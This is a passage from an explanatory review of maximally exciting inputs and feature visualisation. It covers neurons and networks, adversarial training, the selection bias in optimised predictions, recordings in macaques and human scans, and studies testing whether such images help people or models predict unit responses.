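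Which generator worked better also depended on the neurons or network being studied. Neurons in V1 and V4 responded more to the final DeePSim pictures, while inferotemporal neurons responded about equally to the final pictures from both generators. In the artificial networks tested, DeePSim gave higher activations at every layer, including the last. Inferotemporal neurons also responded more to textures between 50 and 90 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and more to objects from 110 milliseconds onwards. An experimenter who scored only the early or only the late part of the response might have reached a different conclusion about which pictures the neurons prefer.

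### Why adversarially trained networks need less regularisation

Instead of restricting the search, researchers can use a network that offers fewer opportunities for noise. Adversarial training does this by altering each training photograph, within a small limit, to make the network's error as large as possible. The network then learns from the altered photograph. If θ stands for the weights, x for a photograph and δ for the change to it, training minimises the average of

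max loss(x + δ; θ), over all δ no larger than ε.

A linear classifier that separates cats from dogs shows why this helps. Suppose that thousands of pixels are each 0.005 brighter, on average, in pictures of cats. Ordinary training gives all of them some weight, because together they are a useful clue. But an adversary that can change every pixel by up to 0.01 can darken these pixels in every cat picture, turning the advantage of 0.005 into a disadvantage of 0.005. Giving them a positive weight then increases the error. A pixel that is 0.2 brighter in cats keeps an advantage of at least 0.19 and remains useful. Training against the adversary therefore removes weight from faint clues and keeps it on strong ones.

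An unregularised search produces noise largely by adding up many faint effects. Adversarial training weakens these effects, so raising the response takes larger changes, which a person is more likely to see. This fits Fel and colleagues' observation that high-frequency patterns are less common in MEIs from adversarially trained networks.

The drawback for AI researchers is that adversarial training produces a different network, whose MEIs may reveal little about an ordinary network already in use. Neuroscientists have more freedom because they use the network only as a source of features for predicting brain responses. The V4 models in *Beyond Pixels* and *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) use an adversarially trained ResNet50. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports these axes, which are directions of change in an image that affect the response, in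 adversarially trained models of the human brain but not in standard ones. If that result holds widely, adversarially trained networks also provide gradients that are a better guide to the brain.

They don't remove the need for regularisers altogether. Elumalai and colleagues still used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make the pixel-based MEIs they compared with their objects. Like the other artificial networks Wang and Ponce tested, an adversarially trained ResNet50 responded more to DeePSim pictures than to BigGAN ones.

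### Telling a preference from an artefact

The most direct check is to edit the picture and measure the unit's response again, without the penalty. With λ at 10, the MEI in the earlier example has L = 1 and H = 0.2, and the unit's response to it is 1.4. Swapping the two amounts gives an image with the same length and a response of 2.2. The higher response shows that the unit prefers fine detail, and the test doesn't require knowing the right value of λ. The same check works for any suspicious detail, as long as the researcher removes the detail and then restores the image's overall contrast.

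Varying the regulariser shows which details depend on it. Halving λ from 10 to 5 doubles H to 0.4 and leaves L unchanged, so the penalty must have been suppressing H. The extra detail could still be noise, which would also increase under a weaker penalty. A detail is more likely to be meaningful if it appears with different kinds of search, such as one in pixels and one with a three-dimensional mesh, since their side effects are unlikely to be the same.

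Researchers can also test the whole procedure on a case where they know the answer, as Elumalai's group did with simulated cells. If it produced stripes in only one position for a complex cell, they would know that it had missed the cell's invariance to position. They can also make MEIs from a network with random weights. Any pattern that appears in these as well as in the trained network's MEIs probably comes from the architecture or the search, not from training.

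An image can also mislead if the search that produced it stopped too early. To check whether their searches had reached a peak, Wang and Ponce took the final BigGAN image from each of 55 experiments and changed it gradually along 10 to 20 directions while recording the neurons. If the image is at a peak, the response should fall on both sides, giving a bell-shaped curve. If the response keeps rising in one direction, a better image lies further along. After searches that had raised firing strongly, 52% of the directions that affected the response gave a bell-shaped curve and 12% gave a steady rise or fall. After less successful searches, the figures were 25% and 36%. Images from those searches are therefore more likely to be a step toward the neuron's preferred image than the preferred image itself.

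For an encoding model, researchers can test the MEI on another model that wasn't used to make it. In the example with two equally bright pixels, the second model's response to the first model's MEI, (1, 0), is 0, which exposes the disagreement. Ideally, the second model should have a different architecture and be trained on different recordings of the same cell, so that it is less likely to share the first one's mistakes. If every available model makes the same mistake, researchers can discover it only by recording the cell's response to the image.

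## Do real neurons respond as the model predicts?

Several groups have made such recordings, and neurons usually do respond strongly to the images that a model predicts will excite them, though often less strongly than predicted. For instance, Ding and colleagues' varied exciting inputs produced 75% of the MEI's response in living mice instead of the predicted 85%. We should expect some shortfall even from a good model, because a search for the highest prediction tends to find images for which the prediction is too high.

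### Why a search finds the model's errors

Suppose a real cell would give a response of exactly 10 to each of 1,000 candidate images. The model's prediction for each image is 10 plus an error drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest of 1,000 such errors is about 3.2 on average, so the highest prediction is about 13.2. When a researcher picks that image and shows it to the cell, the response is 10. The prediction was too high because the researcher picked the image with the largest error, even though the errors average out to about zero over the whole set.

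Searching more candidates widens the gap between the predicted and actual responses. With a million candidates, the highest prediction would be about 14.9, but the cell would still give 10. A gradient search doesn't compare separate candidates, and the model's errors for similar images are not independent. But it also follows any increase in the prediction, whether that increase comes from the cell's response or the model's error. Bladon and Bent found a fourfold advantage for an optimised face image in TRIBE v2, but this is a prediction of the same kind, so it may be too high.

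In practice, some images really are better than others. Suppose the true responses also vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 1,000 images then has a prediction of about 14.6 and produces a response of about 12.3. If τ is the standard deviation of the true responses and σ that of the errors, the share of the predicted advantage that is real is, on average,

τ² / (τ² + σ²),

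which is one half here. The image falls short of its prediction but is still much better than a typical one. Averaging four models with independent errors would halve σ, which raises the real share to 80% and the cell's response to about 12.9. Averaging helps less if the models make the same mistakes.

The errors also tend to grow when an image is out of distribution. Suppose a cell's response rises in proportion to the amount of some feature until that amount reaches 1, then stays level. If no photograph contains more than 1, a straight line fits all the recordings perfectly. But if a search raises the amount to 3, the model will predict three times the cell's actual response. Testing the model on new photographs would not reveal this error, because they would not contain more than 1 either.

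### Testing models on unfamiliar inputs

Models may make large errors even on images very close to ordinary photographs. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* describes encoding models built from 14 existing networks and brain scans of four people. The models predicted activity in brain regions that respond most to faces, bodies or places, and all were about equally accurate. The researchers then computed noise that, when added to photographs, would shift the predictions as far as possible while staying too faint for people to notice, according to a pilot experiment. For one widely used network, adding this noise to a photograph of a face pushed the face area's predicted response far outside the expected range, while the same noise in shuffled order had almost no effect.

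It is reasonable to assume that the brain's response to the altered photographs would barely change, but nobody showed them to people in a scanner to check. The changes made for one standard model often did not affect the others, which suggests that averaging different models would cancel many errors of this kind. Models built from adversarially trained networks were much less sensitive to such changes.

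Recordings of responses to synthetic images provide a more direct test. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* (Ren and Bashivan, 2024) used public recordings from area V4 of three macaques. The monkeys had seen 640 natural-looking images, each showing a computer-generated object on a photographic background, and a set of synthetic patterns. An earlier group had optimised the patterns on a model built from the classifier AlexNet, either to excite one recording site or to excite one site while keeping responses at the others low. The monkeys saw each image at least 31 times, so averaging the responses removes much of the noise.

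Ren and Bashivan built encoding models from 38 networks, fitted them to the natural-looking images only, and correlated their predictions with the recorded responses to images they had not been fitted to. The results for the ResNet50 model were:

| Correlation between predicted and recorded responses | Sites, natural-looking images | Sites, synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | 85% | 38% |
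| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 15% | 22% |
| Below 0.4 | 0% | 40% |

Scores for the 38 models ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 on natural-looking images and from 0.35 to 0.61 on synthetic ones, so the best model on synthetic images did worse than the worst model on natural-looking ones. The scores are correlations, which ignore the overall level of the predictions, so the drop shows that the models were worse at predicting which synthetic images excite a site more, but not whether their predictions were too high. The synthetic images came from an AlexNet model, so most of the 38 models were tested on unfamiliar images but not on images selected for their own errors. A model's own MEIs could be a harder test.

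The networks had features that could predict responses to the synthetic images better. When Ren and Bashivan fitted the ResNet50 model to those images instead, its predictions for them improved, but it could hardly predict responses to the natural-looking ones. Neither set of images was enough to determine the right combination of features. The images used also affected which layer seemed sufficient. For many sites, ResNet50's first layer predicted responses to natural-looking images almost as well as its best layer did, but later layers did much better on synthetic images. A researcher who tested only natural-looking images could have concluded that simple features were enough to explain these sites' responses.

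Combining predictions from the best layers of the five best models improved the score on synthetic images by only 1.6% over the best single model, which suggests that the models share many of their errors. Networks that were better at recognising drawings or corrupted photographs did not predict the neurons' responses any better. Adversarial training was more promising, since all five models with the highest scores on synthetic images had been trained that way. Scores were highest for networks trained against perturbations of intermediate size, so more robustness was not always better.

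### Sounds on which two models disagree

Adversarial training made a larger difference in a study of hearing, *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, by Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026). They compared two encoding models of the human auditory cortex. Both used a network trained to recognise spoken words against background sounds, but one had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training. They had described the design in a shorter paper, *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy* (2025).

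The group first fitted both models to brain scans of people listening to natural sounds. The models predicted responses to new natural sounds about equally well, but their predictions were also nearly identical, so these recordings could not have shown which model was better. The group therefore synthesised sounds on which the models would disagree. For each voxel, a small block of brain tissue in the scan, let p and q be the two models' predicted responses. The program adjusted the sounds to minimise the sum over all voxels of

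cov(p, q)² + ½ (var(p) − V)² + ½ (var(q) − V)².

The covariance is zero when the two models' predictions are unrelated across the set of sounds. The other terms push the predicted responses to vary strongly from sound to sound, so that real differences would stand out from the scanner's noise. The group set V to five times the variance for natural sounds. The synthesized sounds included speech-like sounds, wavering tones and dense clouds of noise. The models' predictions for these sounds also disagreed when the group fitted the models to 20 people whose data had not been used to make the sounds.

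When two models' predictions are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with the real responses cannot add up to more than 1. If one model's correlation is 0.8, the other's can be at most 0.6. The two models therefore can't both be highly accurate under this design, but the design doesn't determine which one will fail.

Six new people then listened to both kinds of sound in a scanner. On natural sounds, the two models were again almost equally accurate. On the synthesised sounds, the 2025 paper reports that the adversarially trained model was slightly more accurate than on natural sounds, while the standard model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. In the 2026 paper, the adversarially trained model was substantially better in every region tested.

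These sounds came from a search similar to the one used to make MEIs, but they are not MEIs, because the group did not design them to produce the highest possible response. The search probably relied mainly on the standard network's errors, since small changes to a sound can easily alter that network's output. A search for an MEI can exploit the same errors, so the near-zero accuracy is a reason to distrust MEIs from standard models until someone has tested them, though it doesn't mean that such models fail on all artificial sounds.

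### Optimised pictures in a brain scanner

Even if a model's predictions are inaccurate, the images it recommends may still work well. Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, tested this in people. They averaged encoding models of eight people from an earlier project and chose three target regions, which respond mainly to faces, bodies and written words. For each target, they prepared four sets of 40 images:

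- the natural images with the highest predicted responses, out of 72,000;
- natural images with average predicted responses;
- synthetic images optimised for the highest predicted response;
- synthetic images optimised for an average predicted response.

Six new people saw all 480 images in a scanner. In every target region, images with the highest predicted responses produced stronger responses than images with average predictions, and this held for both natural and synthetic images. Models fitted to one group of people could therefore be used to select and design images that produce stronger responses in others.

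Comparing the best synthetic images with the best natural ones is a harder test for optimisation. It is also fairly even-handed, because the group chose both sets by their predicted responses, so both should contain images that the model overrates. Responses to the two sets did not differ significantly in the face and body targets, but the natural images produced stronger responses in the word target. The group also examined 11 other regions that respond to the same three categories. Synthetic images produced stronger responses in two of these, a face region near the front of the temporal lobe (aTLfaces) and a body region (FBA1). Natural images produced stronger responses in another face region (mTLfaces) and another word region (VWFA2). Overall, natural images did better in three regions and synthetic images in two, neither of which was a region for which the group had optimised the images.

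The results in the word regions may be due to the generator, which could not produce readable text. It instead made objects that usually carry writing, such as bottles and watches, while the natural images included road signs with legible words. Gu and colleagues had also set the generator to favour realism over variety, so the experiment provides little evidence about images that don't look like photographs.

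The difference between the highest and average sets was larger where the model was more accurate, as the formula for the real share of the advantage suggests. But this relationship is partly a result of how the group measured accuracy. They used the same images, and a large difference between the sets tends to raise the correlation between the model's predictions and the responses. Less noise in a person's scans would also raise both measures.

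In a second session, the group tried to improve the images for the face target by making a separate model for each person. Synthetic images from a person's own model did not excite the target significantly more than images from the group model or from other participants' models. But three other face regions, later in face processing, responded more to the person's own synthetic images than to those made for other people. aTLfaces again responded more to synthetic images than to natural ones, although this second experiment used the same six participants. Scans of this kind average the activity of very many neurons, so they can't confirm the MEI of a single cell.

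### Searching on living neurons

Researchers can avoid a fitted model's errors by letting the neuron's responses guide the search. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues did this in the inferotemporal cortex of six macaques (*Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, 2019). Each round contained 40 synthetic images and 40 fixed reference images, such as faces, places and line drawings. The ten synthetic images that evoked the strongest responses passed unchanged to the next round, and a genetic algorithm produced the other 30. Experiments lasted one to three hours and up to 250 rounds.

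Responses to the synthetic images rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments. The group also compared each site's strongest response to the synthetic images with its strongest response to the reference images. The synthetic images drew the stronger response in 24 of the 25 experiments where the difference was significant. In the other 21, the difference wasn't significant. In one of the few experiments where natural images did better, the most effective were photographs of an animal-care worker in a protective mask and gown, which drew an average of only four more spikes per second than the synthetic images.

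For one neuron, the search repeatedly produced a brown shape topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots. Two days after one of these searches, the group recorded the neuron's responses to synthetic images from every round and to 2,550 natural images. Images from later rounds still produced stronger responses than those from earlier rounds, so lucky scores during the search don't fully explain the improvement. Among the natural images, the neuron responded most strongly to the faces and torsos of monkeys.

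The group also tested the method in the primary visual cortex (V1) of a seventh monkey, where they could check the final images against each site's preferred orientations, which they had measured separately using stripes. Across six experiments, the correlation between the orientations of the lines in the images and the preferred orientations averaged 0.59, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled the data.

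In the searches by Rose and colleagues, the final synthetic images beat reference images already known to excite the site in the following shares of experiments:

| Area | Monkey A | Monkey B |
|---|---|---|
| V1 and V2 | 97% | 89% |
| V4 | 79% | 67% |
| Inferotemporal cortex | 61% | 55% |

The decline could mean that photographs come closer to the best stimulus in later areas, or that searches there stop further from it. The shares may also be slightly too high, because neurons tend to respond less to an image that is shown many times, and the reference images appeared in every round. Responses to them fell a little during a typical experiment.

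### Evolved images against a model's images

Ponce and colleagues also compared the two approaches directly, at two sites in one monkey. While evolving images for these sites, they recorded responses to natural images and used them to fit a model based on one layer of AlexNet. They then used the model to optimise images in three ways: by changing pixels, by changing pixels with random shifts during the search, and by searching the latent space of the generator they had used for the evolved images. In a later session, they showed the sites 1,418 images, including some of each kind, at least 25 times each.

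The evolved images excited the neurons more than the images optimised on the model did. The image generator can't fully explain the difference, because one set of the model-optimised images came from the same generator as the evolved ones. The model predicted responses to natural images reasonably well, but its predictions were too high for the images optimised on it and too low for the evolved images. Selection would produce both errors, because images chosen for high predicted responses tend to be ones whose predictions are too high, and images chosen for high measured responses tend to be ones whose predictions are too low.

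The neurons also responded more strongly to the pixel images made with random shifts than to those made without them. This is some evidence that a regulariser can make an image more effective for a real cell, as well as clearer to a human viewer. The experiment covered only two sites and used a simple model, so a better model might have matched the direct search. Walker and Sinz had already shown in mouse V1 that a model's images can excite most of the selected neurons more than strong controls do.

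### What limits a search on a living cell

A direct search also makes errors, because a neuron's response to the same image varies. Suppose all 40 images in a round would produce the same average response, and single responses vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. The highest response will be about 2.2 above the average by chance. If that image is shown again in the next round, its response will probably be lower, so noise mainly slows the search. But a model makes the same error every time it evaluates the same image, so its errors can repeatedly lead a search towards the wrong image.

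The search may fail if the noise is too strong. Wang and Ponce ran two searches at each site, each with a different generator. In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, one search was more likely to succeed if the other did. They suggest that whether any search works depends partly on the quality of the recording and how responsive the site is.

Recording time is another limit. With 40 images in each of 250 rounds, an experiment tests at most 10,000 synthetic images, usually for a single site, and it has to end when the monkey stops looking at the screen. A fitted model can produce MEIs for hundreds of cells overnight. Xiao and Kreiman compared search methods mainly on artificial units because the same comparisons would have taken too long on real neurons.

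The generator also limits what the search can find, as the failure of every BigGAN search in V1 shows. It can also add details. Some of Ponce and colleagues' evolved images contained a patch of the same shape just right of centre. The patch also appeared in simulated searches that involved no neuron, and they identified it as a fault in the generator. Someone who saw only one evolved image might have mistaken the patch for something the cell preferred.

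### What a successful test proves

An optimised image may excite a cell more than the control images do under the conditions of the recording, but this does not show that the model ranked the best images correctly. In the example of 1,000 equally good images, suppose the controls produce a response of 6. Any of the 1,000 would beat them with its response of 10, regardless of which one had the highest prediction.

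What a test can establish therefore depends on its controls. If a neuron responds more strongly to the maximally exciting input than to random photographs, this shows only that the input is more effective than a typical photograph. If the neuron also responds more strongly to the input than to the best of thousands of photographs, that is stronger evidence that the search found something ordinary images lack. To test whether a particular detail matters, the right control is a copy of the input with that detail removed.

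A population can show a clear effect even when the results for individual cells are uncertain. Suppose a cell's average response is 10 to its MEI and 9 to a control, and single responses vary with a standard deviation of 3. If the experimenter shows each image 20 times, the measured difference has a standard error of about 0.95, so the true difference of 1 will usually go undetected. Averaging the difference over 150 such cells reduces the standard error to about 0.08, which makes the effect obvious. Interpreting one cell's MEI requires enough repetitions to measure the difference in that cell reliably.

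Even a convincing result for one cell doesn't show that no other image would work as well or better. Searches on the neuron with the brown shape produced similar but not identical images on different days. Ponce and colleagues suggest that the cell may tolerate some changes to the image, that noise may have affected the searches, or that the algorithm may have taken different routes. They say it is unclear whether their images are the best possible, or whether a neuron should have a single best image. Finding a stronger image would settle the first question for a given cell, but failing to find one would not, because experimenters can test only a tiny fraction of the possible images. A patch of 100 by 100 black or white pixels allows about 10³⁰¹⁰ images, and an experimenter can show a cell only a few thousand in a day.

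## Do the pictures help anyone predict a unit?

Researchers usually look at a unit's MEI and give the unit a name, such as "dog's ear detector". The name implies that new photographs with dogs' ears should excite the unit and that similar photographs without them should not. Researchers can therefore measure how useful an MEI is by showing it to people who know nothing else about the unit and counting how often they correctly predict the unit's responses.

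Viewers tend to name whatever part of a picture they recognise, which may not be the part that excites the unit. Suppose a unit responds to white tail feathers, and a viewer who sees its MEI writes down "bird". If 200 photographs show birds and only 40 of those birds have white tails, the viewer would expect a strong response to all 200 and be wrong about 160.

An easy test would hide this mistake. Suppose a viewer uses the name to pick the more exciting of two photographs, one of a white-tailed bird and one chosen at random from the 960 that don't excite the unit. In 83% of cases the second photograph doesn't show a bird, so the viewer picks correctly. In the other cases the viewer has to guess. The expected score is about 92%, even though the name is wrong about most birds. If both photographs always showed birds, the score would fall to 50%.

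### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) asked people which of two photographs would excite a channel of InceptionV1 more. One photograph strongly excited the channel, and the other produced a very low response. Participants could also see nine reference images that excited the channel and nine that lowered its response. The references were either natural images or images computed with Olah's method.

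Ten people took part in the first experiment. They were right in 82% of trials with the computed images and 92% with the natural ones. They were also more confident with the natural images and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Without any reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Some correct answers are lucky guesses. If a participant knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest, the expected accuracy is

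k + (1 − k)/2.

An accuracy of 82% then corresponds to a k of 64%, and 92% to a k of 84%. By this rough measure, people could work out the answer from the computed images in almost two thirds of the trials. The images were therefore informative, but less so than photographs that take almost no effort to find.

A second experiment with 23 people gave a wider gap, 72% against 91%. When participants saw only one exciting image and no low-response images, the scores fell to 64% and 73%. Participants did only slightly better on units hand-picked for their clear pictures than on units chosen at random, and the difference was not significant. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants answered correctly for units with confusing reference images. People may be able to match a photograph to a picture without being able to say what the two have in common.

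One objection is that natural references have an unfair advantage when the test images are also natural. The group replies that researchers mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural inputs, and that MEIs ought to help here if they isolate the relevant feature more precisely, as their supporters claim. This is a fair reply, but the task may still favor photographs. If all nine references show birds and only one of the test photographs does, a participant can answer correctly without knowing what about birds excites the unit.

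### Larger and newer networks

InceptionV1 was six years old at the time of that experiment, and larger networks might have been easier to read. With more units, a network could give each feature its own unit instead of having several features share one. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by giving online workers the same task for units from nine networks. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from one million to 400 million images. The researchers chose 84 random units per network, had 30 people judge each unit, and kept 76,000 answers after removing those from inattentive workers.

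With natural references, people scored about 80% for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. People scored higher with natural references than with computed ones in all seven networks for which the group tried both. The group left out computed images for the two vision transformers because it did not trust any existing way of making them.

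Poor searches are unlikely to explain the result, because the group adjusted the search for each unit and required the computed images to excite the unit at least as much as the best photograph did. Computed images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were significantly more helpful than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, as we would expect if adversarial training removes some of the noise. Natural references were still far more helpful than computed images for both networks.

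The group then made the task harder for two of the networks by using photographs from the 99th percentile of responses instead of the most extreme ones. These photographs still excite the unit more than almost all others do. Accuracy fell nearly to chance with computed images and dropped sharply with natural references. With natural references, it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, where the group did not test computed images.

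The responses formed a single hump that tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. This gave no sign that units did one thing at their very highest responses and something else just below, which could have made the test unfair. It seems more likely that people had learned roughly what the most extreme images look like, which is of little help in ranking less extreme ones. The theorems about a function's extremes support this explanation. Some units are easier to predict, such as the curve detector whose weaker responses came from flatter or slightly misaligned curves.

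### Covering part of a photograph

The main argument for MEIs is that they separate the cause of a unit's response from whatever accompanies it. Asking participants to choose between two whole photographs does not test this directly, because they can also rely on what accompanies the cause. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) introduces a task that tests it directly.

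The researchers took a photograph that strongly excited a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels covering part of the image. They placed the square where it kept the channel's response as high as possible in one copy and as low as possible in the other. Participants had to say which copy would excite the channel more. For instance, someone who knows that a channel responds to a dog's eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

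The group divided 250 online participants among five conditions:

- no reference images;
- nine MEIs;
- nine top natural examples;
- five natural examples and four MEIs;
- natural examples blurred everywhere except in the part that mattered most to the unit.

Accuracy was 60% without references and 67% with MEIs. In the other three conditions it was 66% to 67%, and only the differences between having references and having none were significant. By the formula for guessing, participants knew the answer in about 20% of trials without references and 34% with MEIs. Always choosing the copy that left the main object uncovered would have scored 63% without using any information about the unit, and so would always choosing the copy in which the square hid the more uniform area.

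Neither MEIs nor natural examples had an advantage over the other in this task. If MEIs isolated causes in a form that people could use, they should have done better than natural examples. The natural examples' lead in the earlier task may therefore have come partly from overall resemblance between photographs, though the two tasks differ in other ways.

The task also limits how well anyone could do. A square of fixed size cannot neatly cover a small or elongated feature, and in some trials the two copies produced similar responses. Participants tended to do better when the responses were further apart. They did much better on some units than others. One of the easy units seemed to respond to yellow and black together, a combination visible in the references and test photographs.

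### Do more realistic pictures help?

All the computed images in these experiments came from versions of the 2017 method. MACO and VITAL, which produce images with statistics closer to those of photographs, might help viewers more. Fel and colleagues used the covering task to study MACO, and Görgün and colleagues later used it to compare VITAL with MACO and the older Fourier method.

Forty-two people took part in a test of nine units from inside ResNet50 and four output units. Accuracy on the inner units was 95.2% with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the older Fourier method. If the answers were split equally among the three methods, those percentages correspond to 120, 112 and 110 correct answers out of 126, so VITAL led MACO by eight answers and MACO led the Fourier method by two. On the output units, accuracy was 100% with VITAL, 92.9% with MACO and 90.5% with the Fourier method.

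The older method's 87.3% is far above the 67% that people reached with similar pictures in 2021, but the network, units and participants were all different. With only nine units, an easy selection could also have raised every score. The comparison did not include natural examples or a condition without references, so it can rank the three methods but can't show how much any of them helped.

Another study by the group, with 58 people, had three parts. Participants rated how well a picture matched a given class name, rated how well pictures of inner units matched photographs that excite those units, and described pictures in their own words. VITAL did best in all three. The second part strongly favours VITAL, because the method builds its pictures of inner units to match the activations of image patches that excite them. A high rating in that part may mean only that the picture resembles those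 patches.

The third part is more informative because participants had to supply the name themselves. A language model scored how close each description was to the name of the class, with 1 being a perfect match. The typical score for VITAL was more than 0.2 higher than for the other methods. VITAL's less successful pictures scored about 0.5, compared with 0.25 for those from the other methods. All of these pictures were of output units, for which the right name is known. For a unit in the middle of a network, a viewer can confidently write down a clear name that is wrong.

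### Descriptions written by a model

Testing every unit in a network with human participants is too expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that covering the roughly 7,000 units of InceptionV1 would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. Researchers have since begun to use AI models to write the descriptions and test them.

*Letting the neural code speak* does this for 438 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4. For each neuron, the researchers used a digital twin to find the 15 photographs with the highest predicted responses out of 1.2 million. For neurons with graded responses, they also found the 15 with the lowest. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro captioned each photograph in detail, then compared the captions and wrote a short description of what seemed to excite or suppress the neuron. For example, it described one V4 neuron as responding to eye-like shapes with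 strong contrast.

To test a description, Gemini turned it into several prompts, and an image generator drew pictures from them. The digital twin then predicted the neuron's response to each picture. The descriptions were often vague about position, size and angle, so the researchers let a program shift, rescale and rotate each picture to find the best fit. As a control, they did the same with random photographs. The table shows how many neurons had at least one picture that reached the top or bottom 5% of responses to photographs.

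| Area and target | Pictures made from the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, top 5% | 96.1% of neurons | 8.8% |
| V4, bottom 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, top 5% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, bottom 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The descriptions clearly contain information about what excites the neurons. The V1 descriptions mentioned edges, orientation and stripe width, although the researchers had not told Gemini to look for these. The result for suppression in V1 was weaker, possibly because an exact angle or stripe width is hard to put into words, or because it is hard to get an image generator to draw it.

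A description can pass this test and still mislead. If a neuron responds only to white feathers, pictures made from "a small brown bird with a white tail, on a branch" would excite it, and the bird and the branch would seem to matter. The test shows that something in the description is enough to excite the neuron, but not which part is necessary. The test could also miss variations that the neuron tolerates. For example, the pictures generated for the eye-like neuron did not reflect how little the background colour mattered.

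The researchers point out two further limits. They did not show the pictures to the animals, and all the models had probably learned from similar photographs, so the models may agree with one another for reasons unrelated to the neurons. The procedure also used no MEIs, so we can't tell from the results whether adding them would have improved the descriptions.

### Which images help a model most?

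*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, November 2026) compares different kinds of evidence directly. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on two image encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, using four photograph datasets. They then asked GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, which of two new photographs would activate a given latent more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The two photographs were similar overall but activated the latent to very different degrees, so a vague name such as "bird" would rarely be enough to choose between them. The test covered 1,000 latents for each combination of encoder and dataset, with five pairs of photographs per latent.

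The altered images in this study are edited versions of photographs, not MEIs. The group took a photograph that activated the latent, increased or reduced the latent's contribution to the encoder's internal description of the photograph, and used a decoder to turn the result back into a picture. The viewer can compare the two versions and see what changed. In one example, photographs that activated a latent showed birds with pale tails, but it was unclear from them whether the latent responded to the tail's colour, its pose or the bird being in flight. In the altered versions, the tail became whiter as the latent increased.

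The average column below is the mean of all eight combinations of encoder and dataset:

| Evidence given to the model | Birds (NABirds), DINOv3 | Everyday objects (ImageNet), DINOv3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence description | 62.8% | 74.1% | 63.6% |
| Top natural examples | 66.3% | 74.7% | 66.8% |
| Top examples and altered images | 68.2% | 71.4% | 67.5% |
| Top examples and low-activating photographs | 73.0% | 76.9% | 71.7% |
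| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 76.2% | 72.7% |

Adding low-activating photographs to the top examples raised accuracy by about five percentage points on average. Also adding altered images raised it by one more point, with a gain in seven of the eight combinations. Photographs that do not activate a latent are much easier to obtain than altered images, so they are the better first addition.

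The altered images helped more when the model could see them while choosing. In a smaller test with 200 latents from the bird photographs, GPT-5.6-Terra had to summarise the evidence in one sentence and then choose from that sentence alone. Adding altered images to the top examples raised its score from 62.9% to 64.7%. When it also had low-activating photographs, adding altered images made no real difference (67.3% without, 67.1% with). When it could see the images themselves, the same addition raised its score from 69.4% to 72.9%, so a one-sentence summary can lose information that the pictures contain.

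The altered images might help more if the method were more reliable. When Gu and colleagues fed them back into the encoder, the latent had changed in the intended direction in only 64% of cases, so some of the images may have shown the effect of something other than the latent.

### Are the pictures meant for experts?

Supporters of MEIs can reply that untrained viewers are the wrong people to test, because an MEI is a tool for specialists, who combine it with other tests.

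The experiments provide some evidence that experts do not read the pictures better than lay people. Borowski and colleagues included people who had worked with image networks or feature visualisation, and found no significant difference between them and lay participants. In the covering task, the two lead researchers, who knew exactly how the task worked, answered all the questions themselves and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the online workers. Showing natural examples together with MEIs worked no better than showing either kind alone.

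But these experts made quick choices from a fixed set of images. The online workers took four to nine seconds per trial in the covering task. The people who studied the ten curve detectors spent months on them and could read the weights, draw their own test images and change their minds. The experiments are evidence against treating an MEI as an explanation that anyone can understand at a glance, but they did not test its use as one of several tools in a long investigation.

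The evidence for that use comes from individual cases. For the Stable Diffusion latent for diagonal compositions and the language-model latent for famous people, for example, computed inputs showed something that wasn't obvious from the natural examples. But researchers usually publish the cases that worked, so we can't tell from these cases how often an MEI leads to a better hypothesis and how often to a false one.

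A fairer test would give two groups of experts the same units, the same tools and several days, but let only one group see MEIs. Both groups would then predict the units' responses to new inputs, including some that excite the units only moderately. If the group with MEIs made better predictions, or equally good ones sooner, that would directly support the reply.
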